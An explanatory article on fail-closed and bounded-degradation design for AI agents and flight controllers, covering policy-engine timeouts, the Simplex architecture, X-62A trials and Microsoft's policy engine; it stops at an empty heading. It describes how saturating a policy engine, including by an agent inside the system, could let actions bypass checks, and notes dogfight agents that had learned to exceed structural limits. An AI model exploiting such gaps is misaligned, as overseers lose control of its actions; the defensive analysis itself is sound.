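# Fail-closed and bounded-degradation design for AI systems

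## What it means to lose capability before oversight

Fail-closed and bounded-degradation design means building AI systems so that, when a component fails, the system loses some of its capabilities before people lose the means to supervise it. The component may be a model, a data source, a network link, a rule-checking service or a human reviewer. It fails if it crashes, times out, runs out of capacity, works from stale data or returns a wrong result. The idea is older than AI and comes from railway signals, door locks and computer access control. It applies more directly to AI systems now that companies let language models take actions as well as write text.

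An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other software. Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department has read an invoice and is about to pay the supplier. It must first submit the payment to a policy engine, which is software that applies explicit rules and returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or send to a person. Two seconds pass and the engine returns no answer. The payment may be proper, but the check needed to establish that did not finish.

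### Five responses to one timeout

If the check a payment needs cannot finish, the system can refuse the payment, which is called failing closed, or send it anyway, which is called failing open. It can also fail stale, which means continuing with the last decision or configuration known to be good. Here, that would be the policy engine's last answer for this supplier. The system can also do less, for example by preparing the payment order without sending it and continuing to answer questions about past invoices. This is bounded degradation if engineers fixed that smaller set of permitted actions and tested it in advance. Or the system can pass the decision to a person, who then serves as a fallback. A fallback is a person, or a simpler model, controller or procedure, that takes over when the primary one fails or a rule excludes it. Aircraft researchers, for example, back up a learned controller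 with a simple verified one.

Asking a person mostly postpones the choice, because reviewers may be asleep or have a backlog. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a proposed reference architecture for agents, therefore sets a deadline for each human approval. If no one answers in time, the system applies a safe default from the organisation's policy.

An old decision may no longer be valid. The supplier may have changed its bank account since yesterday, or the finance director may have withdrawn the agent's authority an hour ago. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, allows a decision to be reused only when the action, the policy and the state all match the original ones. Sharma and Shah propose a cached authorisation for low-risk, repetitive work, lasting until it expires or is revoked, and a live check for high-risk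 actions.

An agent left to choose its own response to a failure would probably just try again. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents by injecting faults into the tools they reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The agents treated the failures as temporary and repeated their calls with small changes, without working out whether the fault would last. One agent, asked about upcoming AI conferences, gave up on its tools and answered from its training data. The answer was good because the subject was familiar. Improvising around these tool faults could lead to a bad answer at worst, but improvising around a missing permission would amount to failing open. This is a reason to put the response to a failed check in code outside the model.

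### Four kinds of oversight control

A failing system should give up its oversight controls last, because they keep it answerable. These controls are authority, evidence, privacy protection and safety checks. Authority determines who may permit an action, for example, a clerk for small payments and a senior approver for large ones. Evidence is the records and alerts that an auditor can later use to reconstruct what happened. Privacy protection keeps information such as a supplier's bank details from people and programs that have no reason to see it. Safety checks test whether an action is dangerous in itself, often with a safety classifier, a model that assesses requests, outputs or proposed actions.

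Audit logging and privacy protection can conflict, because an audit trail holds copies of the data that privacy protection is meant to guard. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) suggests splitting the trail in two, so that the organisation always keeps the governance metadata but holds the content of each step under stricter controls and opens it only for incident investigations. If the filter that strips account numbers from the log breaks, any payment the system makes will either go unrecorded or leak an account number. The system can avoid both by refusing the payment.

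### Why "fail-safe" has no single direction

In computing, refusal as a default can be traced to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, credits him with the idea and includes it, under the name "fail-safe defaults", among eight design principles for controlling access to stored data. A system should start from no access and grant it on stated conditions, rather than start from open access and list the exceptions. The paper argues that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who have a right to enter, so somebody soon finds the fault, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let the wrong ones in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same reasoning applies to the timeout in the accounts department, where permission should be refused if the policy engine doesn't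 answer.

Railway semaphore signals and lorry brakes are similarly designed so that a failure leads to stopping, which is the safe outcome in both cases. A cable holds the signal arm at "clear", and if the cable snaps, gravity drops the arm to "danger" (stop). In a lorry, air pressure holds the spring brakes off, so a burst air line applies them.

It is harder to decide how an electrically locked door should fail. If a fire cuts the power and the lock opens, people can get out and firefighters can get in, but a thief can get in too. If the lock stays shut, the property is secure but people may die. NIST, the American standards institute, defines the two outcomes separately. *Fail safe* means ending a system's functions in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, though security may still be compromised. *Fail secure* means ending them in a way that preserves the secure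 state, though damage may still occur. A draft from the international standards group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 (2016) makes the same distinction between systems that should limit the danger from a fault, such as flight controllers and traffic signals, and cryptographic systems, which should keep maximum security, if necessary by denying service.

Engineers use these terms less consistently than those entries suggest. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) collects definitions from several fields and finds some that contradict each other. Several authors call a system fail-safe if it reaches a safe state after a failure, while Möller and Hansson reserve the word for a system designed not to fail at all. The entry for *fail-safe* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, includes a note that the safe conditions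 should be defined for the particular application. Without that definition, an engineer cannot tell from the word whether the lock should fail locked or unlocked.

Buildings often avoid the dilemma with a door that works differently on each side. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out and lets insiders leave only in an emergency. Designers of an AI system can likewise choose, for each action, whether a failure blocks or allows it.

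### The ordering rule

The ordering rule is the requirement that a component failure reduce what a system can do before it weakens any oversight control. The formal version below comes from no published standard; it condenses what several recent architectures require piecemeal. Let F be the set of failed components and A(F) the set of actions the system then allows, so that A(∅) is the set it allows when nothing has failed. Let C(a) be the controls that an action a requires. For every F:

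- A(F) ⊆ A(∅): the system allows nothing during a failure that it would not allow in normal operation.
- Every action a in A(F) still passes every control in C(a).

The first condition prevents a breakdown from granting new powers. A recovery script that gains administrator rights only during an outage violates it. The second condition prevents an action from going through because its check is down. If the policy engine would have allowed the supplier's payment, sending it during the timeout satisfies the first condition but violates the second, because the authority check never finished.

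Designers can defeat the rule by letting C(a) depend on F. The policy "Record every payment, unless the logging service is down" would then comply even though payments made during an outage go unrecorded. Emergency measures must also be in A(∅) from the start, because the first condition forbids any action that becomes permissible only through a failure. For an automated vehicle, these measures include pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that its designers intend it to reach when it cannot continue its trip. They also include break-glass access, which is emergency authority to bypass a normal control. The organisation names the people who hold this authority in advance and records every use.

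*Governed MCP* (2026) gives a small example of losing capability before oversight. Its design puts the permission check for agents' tool calls in the operating-system kernel. The check uses the agent's own model and must afterwards restore the agent's working state. If the restoration fails, the system treats the session as compromised and shuts it down, losing the conversation but keeping the audit record valid.

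A system that stops altogether also complies with the rule, since the empty set is a subset of every set. In distributed computing, safety means that a system never reaches a bad state, and liveness means that it eventually reaches a good one. Following a 1999 classification by Gärtner, *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022) calls a system "masking" if it keeps both under faults, "fail-safe" if it keeps only safety, and "non-masking" if it keeps only liveness. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) gives traffic lights that all turn red as an example of a fail-safe system, and a replicated database that always answers, sometimes with an outdated value, as an example of a non-masking one. The ordering rule is a safety property and does not require liveness. It sets an upper bound on A(F) but no lower bound, and *A model of actors and grey failures*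 cautions that a system that merely stops is often not what its users need.

How much can safely continue is therefore a separate problem. *HALO* (2026) analyzes a closely related problem mathematically. It represents an agent's work as an acyclic graph of components that depend on one another. At any moment, only some components have the support they need. Its first theorem shows that there is a single largest set of components in which each has current support and all its declared dependencies are also in the set. A system that admits exactly this set keeps as much running as the graph justifies. The guarantee covers only declared dependencies, so a component in the set can still rely on a failed one through an undeclared dependency.

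### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them dangerous, and the permission check is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Ten actions a day will arrive while the check is down. If the system fails open, all ten go through unchecked, including one dangerous action every ten days on average. If it fails closed, it refuses all ten, nearly all of them harmless.

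Let H be the harm from one dangerous action and R the harm from refusing one harmless action. Failing open causes 0.1 × H of harm a day and failing closed causes 9.9 × R, so failing closed is better whenever H is more than 99 times R. The outage rate multiplies both sides, so a more reliable check reduces the harm from either policy without changing which is better. H is probably more than 99 times R when the choice is between a fraudulent payment and a late one, but it may not be when the choice is between a bad film recommendation and a missing one.

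All this assumes that failures happen at random. An attacker who can cause them, perhaps by flooding the policy engine with requests, can choose which actions arrive while the engine is down. If all ten of the day's unchecked actions are the attacker's, a system that fails open lets through ten dangerous actions a day instead of one every ten days. This is a hundredfold increase, even though the check's availability is still 99.9%. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that careful design can make an accidental bypass as unlikely as one wishes, but that a mechanism users can bypass deliberately has little value as protection.

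An agent inside the system can also cause the flood. In *Governed MCP*, a "Classic" tier agent that saturates the queue can delay decisions for a "System" agent waiting behind it. If actions proceeded on timeout, an agent could use that delay to bypass the check. Failing closed prevents this, but anyone who can keep the check down all day then stops all 10,000 actions.

The calculation changes again when refusals can cause harm. Suppose one refusal in a hundred is as damaging as a dangerous action. Ten refusals a day then cause one such harm every ten days, the same rate as failing open, in addition to the lesser harm from the other refusals. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can be unsafe when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. Depending on the task, the robot should instead make a controlled retreat, maintain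 stable support, set the load down or hand over to a human. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a framework that halts all actions by default if its governance software crashes, and acknowledges that this may itself cause failures in time-critical work.

### A check that runs and is wrong

A check that returns a well-formed but mistaken verdict doesn't time out, so it never triggers a fail-closed rule. In the example above, such mistakes probably let through more dangerous actions than failing open during outages would. The check handles 9,990 actions a day, about 100 of them dangerous. If it misses 1% of those, about one dangerous action gets through every day, ten times as many as failing open would allow. The miss rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for the two to be equal.

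Some monitors perform much worse. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports that its robot monitor, at one sensitivity setting, missed 38.7% of violations overall and caught only 24.8% of those involving a human too close to the robot. At that overall miss rate, the monitor in the example would let through nearly 39 dangerous actions a day.

*Governed MCP* handles the two kinds of failure separately. If the model behind the check has not loaded, has run out of memory or has deadlocked, the system denies the action. To guard against "garbage-but-confident" output, it uses a calibration test for each model at start-up and a further "constitutional" layer of checks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which addresses firms under operational-resilience rules, argues more generally that AI components typically get worse rather than stop working. It recommends running known test cases through the model,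 watching for drift in the data, and deciding in advance how much error the firm will tolerate before it treats the model as failed. A check that gives wrong answers can then be treated as unavailable, which triggers the fail-closed rule, but only if the tests can reveal the errors.

### Degraded modes in the architectures of 2026

Recent architecture papers largely agree that a system should block actions when the check on them is lost outright. In *Faramesh*, a crash, timeout or network split produces a denial, and no action proceeds without an explicit permit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats denial as the only acceptable default where regulation requires governance guarantees. Sharma and Shah write, "Runtime components must not interpret unavailability as permission to bypass control."

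Sources differ more over what may continue. The nearest official term for bounded degradation is NIST's *fail soft*, the selective shutdown of affected, non-essential functions, but the definition doesn't specify which functions are essential. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) sets separate rules for each failed component. Its agents manage computing infrastructure and normally test their proposals on a digital twin, a simulation of the real installation. While the twin is down, the system permits only actions that do not increase power draw, move workloads or alter routing, and holds all others. If the agents lose contact with their coordinator, each freezes its proposals at the last configuration that worked for all of them, which is failing stale. Allowing actions without validation while the twin is down complies with the ordering rule only if the designers had already decided that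 such mild actions never need the twin.

*JW-ASTClaw* (2026), an agent system for a solar telescope at a remote site with an unreliable network, has a fuller chain of fallbacks. In normal operation, a remote language model advises on observations. If the network fails, the perception software produces plain data summaries without a language model, and a smaller local model is meant to take over the decisions. The next fallbacks are the original rule-based program and then a human observer. Three failed calls in a row trigger the first fallback within a minute, and the system logs every switch with its time. Separate safety layers validate every command before execution, so the check does not depend on the language model being right. The local model does not yet have its hardware or any benchmark results.

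The telescope returns to full operation after a single successful call, so an intermittent connection could make it switch repeatedly in and out of full operation. Sharma and Shah want control policies to damp this kind of oscillation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets a stricter condition for robots, which should resume only after the fault is resolved and someone has renewed the robots' authority to act.

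Sharma and Shah also require the system to record that it is in a degraded mode and to prevent anyone from mistaking that mode for normal operation. An assistant working from local rules may look the same on screen as one using its full model. Staff who cannot tell the difference will trust its answers as much as usual, and no one will hurry to repair a fault they cannot see.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, concentrates on the moment before an action takes effect. In one illustrative case, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment to a supplier, but company policy requires further approval above $50,000 and none is on file. The system holds the payment order before it takes effect, escalates it to an approver, and issues a receipt recording the requester's identity, the policy version, the unmet condition and the time. Once the approval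 arrives, the same request goes through, and a new receipt links back to the refusal. The policy check works here and only the approval is missing, but Sure asks for similar caution when sources conflict, memory is stale or audit evidence is incomplete. The framework uses "fail closed" to cover blocking, holding, escalating and narrowing an action, though narrowing is closer to bounded degradation in the vocabulary above.

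Neither framework has been tested much. Sure's cases are hypothetical, and Sharma and Shah present no large-scale empirical evaluation of their architecture. Their proposed future work includes experiments that deliberately break the policy, telemetry and identity services.

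## A learned flight controller with a verified backup

An accounts agent can leave a payment unsent while its policy engine is down, but an aircraft in flight needs a new command many times a second, so it cannot fail closed by doing nothing. If engineers cannot trust the software that supplies those commands, they need a backup ready to take over. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described one such design, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified normally flies the aircraft, while a monitor predicts where its commands will lead. A simple, verified controller takes over before the aircraft reaches a state from which it cannot recover. The takeover reduces performance but leaves the safety check running, as the ordering rule requires.

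Engineers now use a broader term, runtime assurance, which also covers designs that adjust a dangerous command instead of replacing the controller outright.

### Why the backup should be simple

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but proven correct. The fast program runs first and may rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. A single pass then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is always correct, regardless of how the first sort is done.

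Sha's 2001 paper argues against having three teams write the complex program separately and letting the three versions vote, instead of adding a simple backup. It uses a small model, which Foo summarises in a set of slides named after the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The model assumes that a program's reliability falls exponentially with its complexity divided by the effort spent on it. Suppose one team with the whole budget would reach a reliability of 0.9. With a third of the budget each, three teams reach 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a majority vote among their programs is right only 82% of the time. Voting beats the single program only if that program would already have been about 96% reliable, and that assumes the three versions fail independently, which is hard to ensure. A backup with a tenth of the complexity, built on half the budget, would reach about 0.98.

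No quick test can establish that a steering command is the right one, in the way that a program can check that a list is in order. Sha's solution is to let the system carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the backup can still stabilise the aircraft afterwards. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

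### The recoverable set

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but no braking will save it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this example to separate the states that break no limit now from the smaller set in which the system can go on respecting its limits. Let K be the set of states that break no limit, and let φ(t; x) be the state the system reaches t seconds after the backup takes over in state x. The recoverable set is then

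S = {x : φ(t; x) is in K for every t ≥ 0}.

The recoverable set depends on the backup as well as on the limits. For example, a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable set on the same road.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a backup that brakes at 5 m/s², needs 40 m to stop. This is the stopping distance v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, which gives 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If the brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the measurement, the car covers another 2 m before it starts to slow, so the backup must take over at least 42 m from an obstacle. If the monitor switches to the backup only at 40 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

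With a delay of τ seconds, the distance to the obstacle must be at least v²/2b + vτ. Delay thus removes from the recoverable set every position within a further vτ of the point of no return, and the loss grows with speed. The 42 m also assumes that the car holds a steady speed during the delay and that the brakes perform as specified. Small changes to those assumptions move the takeover point:

| Situation at 20 m/s | Latest safe takeover |
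|---|---|
| Delay of 0.1 s, braking at 5 m/s² | 42 m |
| Same, but the primary controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 43.2 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 50 m |
| Delay of 0.1 s, wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 52 m |

In *RAYA* (2026), drone missions failed when commands were corrected too late. The drone had to fly six figure-of-eight cycles in the wind from two fans, with either a 3-gram attachment or a 40% loss on one motor. A filter that corrected commands after the main controller had chosen them completed none of its ten missions. By the time it requested a correction, there was almost never a permissible command left. RAYA's own method, which learns where and when to intervene, completed all ten. Ten flights of one manoeuvre are a small sample, but the difference is large.

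An aircraft's recoverable set has no formula as short as the car's. Sha's approach is to find, in advance, the largest ellipsoid of states that fits inside the limits and that the aircraft never leaves once the backup has control. The monitor switches to the backup at the ellipsoid's edge. The ellipsoid may leave out many recoverable states, so the backup will sometimes interrupt a safe manoeuvre. Another approach is to simulate the backup on board from the current state and check that it reaches a condition already known to be safe. A car can stop, which is the idea behind the minimal risk condition on roads, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep flying, so its safe condition might be a level circle. Simulation usually captures more of the recoverable set than the ellipsoid does, but its forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

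In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to reduce the unnecessary interruptions on a wheeled robot. They build the recoverable set for the robot's current conditions and let the system choose among several verified backups. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when its main controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

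### One control cycle

F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns the architecture into requirements for designers. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and it first issued F3269 in 2017. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though it may also apply to crewed ones. With its components, and the on-board simulation that Hobbs and colleagues describe, one control cycle runs as follows:

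1. An *input manager* reads the sensors. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass bearing of 400 degrees, and checks the rest for consistency.
2. The learned controller proposes a command, for example a steep bank to the left.
3. The *safety monitor* predicts where the aircraft will be after carrying out that command until the next cycle. It then simulates the backup taking over from there.
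4. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and ends in a safe condition, a switch sends the learned controller's command to the aircraft.
5. If it doesn't, the switch sends the backup's command. The monitor may return control to the learned controller later, once its behaviour is acceptable again.

The safety argument is a short induction. Suppose the aircraft starts in the recoverable set. The monitor lets through only commands that keep it there. Otherwise the backup flies, and by the definition of the recoverable set, it can keep the aircraft within its limits. The aircraft is therefore recoverable at every later cycle. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

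F3269 limits where designers may rely on this argument. They must identify the conditions under which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one backup can handle it, and use the system only where both hold. They must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as the vτ term does in the braking example. The backup may use only data that the input manager has checked, and its output must be ready when the switch happens. Designers should also prevent rapid switching back and forth, which the solar telescope's one-call recovery rule makes more likely.

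The monitor can fail too. F3269 requires designers to detect and handle such failures but doesn't prescribe the response. Under the ordering rule, the system should switch to the backup when the monitor fails, since nothing is then checking the learned controller.

### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

The best-known flights of learned controllers under this kind of supervision took place in the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Machine-learning agents began flying it in late 2022 under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2023) lists four developers whose agents flew the aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. In September 2023, an agent fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and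 DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulated runs. According to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that earlier simulations had no rule against exceeding the F-16's structural limits and that developers added such rules shortly before the live flights. Because the agents had once learned to win without those limits, it made sense to supervise them from outside.

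Part of that supervision came from a system of "safety trips" that the X-62A has had since the late 1990s, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The safety pilots could also disengage the agent themselves at any time.

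Kohler reports that the pilots did not use that switch during the dogfights. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while agents flew parts of a dogfight against a simulated threat, and according to FlightGlobal neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Kohler's announcement does not give the number of times the monitor tripped automatically during the programme, so the published zero covers only the pilots' own interventions in the dogfights.

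It also provides little evidence about the backup. If nobody took over during a dogfight, the dogfights did not test whether a takeover at close range would have worked. The flights also did not test an aircraft without a safety pilot, since the last resort was always a person. F3269 allows a person to fill that role, but a person is not a verified controller in Sha's sense. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes a new agent for evading missiles, still with test pilots aboard to disengage it.

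The flights showed that supervision independent of the controller is useful in practice. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), engineers could change the agent on board within minutes. The trip system stayed the same throughout. Gray told The Air Current that all of these tests counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

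### Tests of the takeover itself

A human pilot did test a mathematical safety filter on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Their system, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

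command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of its recoverable set, and β sets how sharply the system reacts. λ is close to 0 far from the edge, where the pilot flies freely, and is 1 at the edge, where the backup, a level 180-degree turn, has full control.

The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace. The filter kept the g-force it commanded within the limit, but the measured g-force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the real controls' response was more complicated than the filter's model assumed. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. Under the stricter F3269, any breach of the predefined bounds counts as a system failure, so a designer working to it would have to set the commanded limit below the true one. The aircraft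 also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. A stronger backup response would have reduced this motion but given the pilot less control.

Guardrails supervised a person, and the DARPA agents flew under the older trip system. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a neural-network controller with a related filter, but only in simulation, on a detailed model of the X-62A.

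The clearest case of a takeover that probably saved a life also involved a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had been on the jets for less than two years. It works like Simplex, with the pilot as the unverified controller, and is equally effective whether the pilot is unconscious or mistaken.

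Results with learned controllers in 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first neural network to control a satellite's orientation in orbit, on the small satellite InnoCube, launched in January 2025. A "Safety Cage" monitors the telemetry and turns the network off if a reading passes a preset limit, leaving the satellite idle. Idling is reasonable here because a satellite stays in orbit without steering, and each test lasted at most 15 minutes. The controller passed its test, but *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that the monitor never intervened in the reported experiments, so the takeover remained untried, as it did in the dogfights.

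In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed 7 of 36 attempts at one mission on its own, and 19 or 20 with a safety layer, or "shield", that could slow the drone or push it away from obstacles. The shield more than doubled the success rate, which shows that supervision need not reduce performance when the primary controller is weak. But 16 or 17 attempts still failed, so the shield was no substitute for a better controller. F3269 likewise advises designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor primary function.

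### Where the guarantee can fail

The induction depends on an accurate model of the machine. If the monitor in the braking example assumes 5 m/s² and the wet road allows only 4, it will take over at 42 m as designed, but the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from that model. The usual remedy is to build the uncertainty into the model, which makes the recoverable set smaller and the interruptions more frequent. Guardrails flew with a model that treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind. It worked with small overshoots in tests that covered a limited part of what an F-16 can do.

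Sensors matter just as much, because the monitor can only act on the state it measures. If a distance sensor reads 3 m too high, the backup takes over at 39 m instead of 42 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s. The input manager in F3269 would catch a negative distance and could catch a sudden jump, but a steady 3 m error might pass unless a second sensor gave a different reading. If the software that interprets the camera image misses the obstacle altogether, the monitor has no distance to compare with the 42 m threshold. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture from control to perception for this reason.

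The backup must also be free of the fault that disabled the primary. A second copy of the same neural network would very likely make the same mistake on the same input. *GURU* (2026) cites experience in nuclear power, where the main worry about shared failures in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. The 777's two controllers follow this principle in their control laws. Different software does not help with physical damage, though. A jammed rudder changes how the aircraft responds to both controllers, so the recoverable set that engineers calculated for the healthy aircraft may no longer apply.

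Sha also requires that a fault in the complex software not be able to corrupt the backup or the switch, or keep the backup from running on time. If both controllers share a processor and the learned one uses all the processor time, the verified one will respond correctly but late. In the braking example, each tenth of a second of delay adds 2 m to the stopping distance.

### From flight limits to spending limits

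*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of Simplex as limiting a learned controller's authority rather than making the controller itself verifiable. Companies would probably want the same for language-model agents, which nobody can fully verify either, but K, the set of states that break no limit, is hard to define for them. An aircraft's minimum altitude can be given in feet, whereas no measurement gives the distance between an honest email and a misleading one. Whether a message does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. Without K there is no recoverable set, so the monitor has no boundary at which to switch to the backup.

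The other parts of the design are missing as well. A flight monitor can use an aircraft's equations of motion to look several seconds ahead, but there is no comparable model of how a customer or colleague will respond to an agent. There is also no simple, verified program that could take over a half-drafted contract and finish it safely. Another language model could continue the work, but it is also a learned component and has not been proven safe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for checking changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, acknowledges that its gate enforces a strict procedure for admitting a change, while the judgement about what the change means remains probabilistic.

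Still, some of an agent's actions have measurable limits. A company can cap how much an agent spends, require a saved copy before it deletes anything, and restrict which addresses it can message. For these actions, K and the effect of delay can again be defined. Suppose the cap is $10,000 a day, the ledger that the monitor reads is one minute behind, and the agent can make up to five payments of $200 in that minute. Up to $1,000 may have left the account without appearing in the ledger, so the monitor must stop payments when the ledger shows $9,000. This $1,000 corresponds to the 2 m in the braking example. The company could eliminate it by deducting each payment from the day's allowance before sending it.

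The backup can be very simple here because refusing a payment or keeping a file takes no skill, but timing it is harder. A car approaching an obstacle passes through many states in which braking still works, but an email may be impossible to undo as soon as the agent sends it. The check therefore has to come before the action, unless the company allows time for a later one by holding messages in an outbox for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for a month.

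These limits restrict the size of a loss but not the kind of loss. A $200 payment to a fraudster satisfies the cap just as a $200 payment to a real supplier does, and a permitted address can receive a confidential file. The spending cap guarantees that the company loses no more than $10,000 a day to fraudulent payments, as long as every payment goes through the account the monitor controls.

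## Permission checks for AI agents: Microsoft's toolkit and Claude Code

A spending cap works only if software checks every payment before it leaves the account, and that software can break. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a short record of one design decision, sets out what the policy engine in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit should do when a check breaks. Anthropic documents the same situation for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the check is a safety classifier that judges what the agent is about to do. Both designs refuse an action when the check gives no answer. Claude Code also leaves some decisions to a person, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that people make them badly.

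### An engine with no switch to fail open

Microsoft's engine compares each action an agent proposes with a set of rules. The comparison can fail if the data describing the action is malformed, a rule contains a pattern that won't compile, or an outside service the engine consults doesn't reply. Under a design Microsoft adopted on 10 April 2026, the engine responds to any unexpected error by immediately denying the action, and no configuration setting makes it fail open. It also records an audit entry marked as an error and logs a full technical trace with a snapshot of the context.

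Suppose an administrator writes a rule to stop the accounts agent from paying suppliers whose names match a pattern, but leaves a closing bracket out of the pattern. The engine can't compile it, so it denies every payment that reaches the rule until somebody corrects the mistake. Staff will probably notice the same day, and the log will show which pattern is broken.

A timeout leads to the same denial, but the underlying fault can clear by itself. For example, if the engine queries an outside service to check whether a supplier is approved and the query times out, it refuses the payment. If the agent resubmits the payment after the service recovers, the engine evaluates it in full and allows it. The engine doesn't reuse an earlier answer, so the design rules out failing stale as well as failing open.

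Microsoft wants to stop attackers from bypassing the rules by deliberately sending malformed data or exhausting the engine's resources to cause errors. It also argues, much as Saltzer and Schroeder did in 1975, that people notice wrongful denials and fix them quickly, but may not notice fail-open errors.

The visibility argument applies only to mistakes that raise an error. If the administrator types a wrong letter instead of dropping a bracket, the pattern compiles but matches no supplier, so the engine lets through every payment the rule should have stopped and treats each one as a normal pass. Testing each new rule on a payment it should block would catch this mistake.

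A denial also goes unnoticed if no one is watching, so an agent working overnight can be refused repeatedly until morning. The context snapshot creates another risk, because a failed payment check may copy a supplier's bank details into the error log. Microsoft's record doesn't specify what the engine should do if it can't write the audit entry.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can ask an outside program, called an admission webhook, whether to allow a change before accepting it. The operator uses the `failurePolicy` setting to choose what happens if the webhook doesn't answer. `Fail`, the default, rejects the change, and `Ignore` accepts it. `Ignore` is reasonable for a webhook that only adds labels. For a webhook that enforces a security rule, `Ignore` violates the ordering rule because it accepts changes without the security check whenever the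 webhook doesn't answer.

`Fail` can also cause trouble. If the webhook runs on the machines it guards and must approve its own containers, Kubernetes may refuse to restart it after a crash because the webhook isn't running to approve the restart. Operators avoid this by exempting those containers from the check. Microsoft's engine does not offer that choice, though a team that finds it too strict can still remove the toolkit.

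### The order of decisions in auto mode

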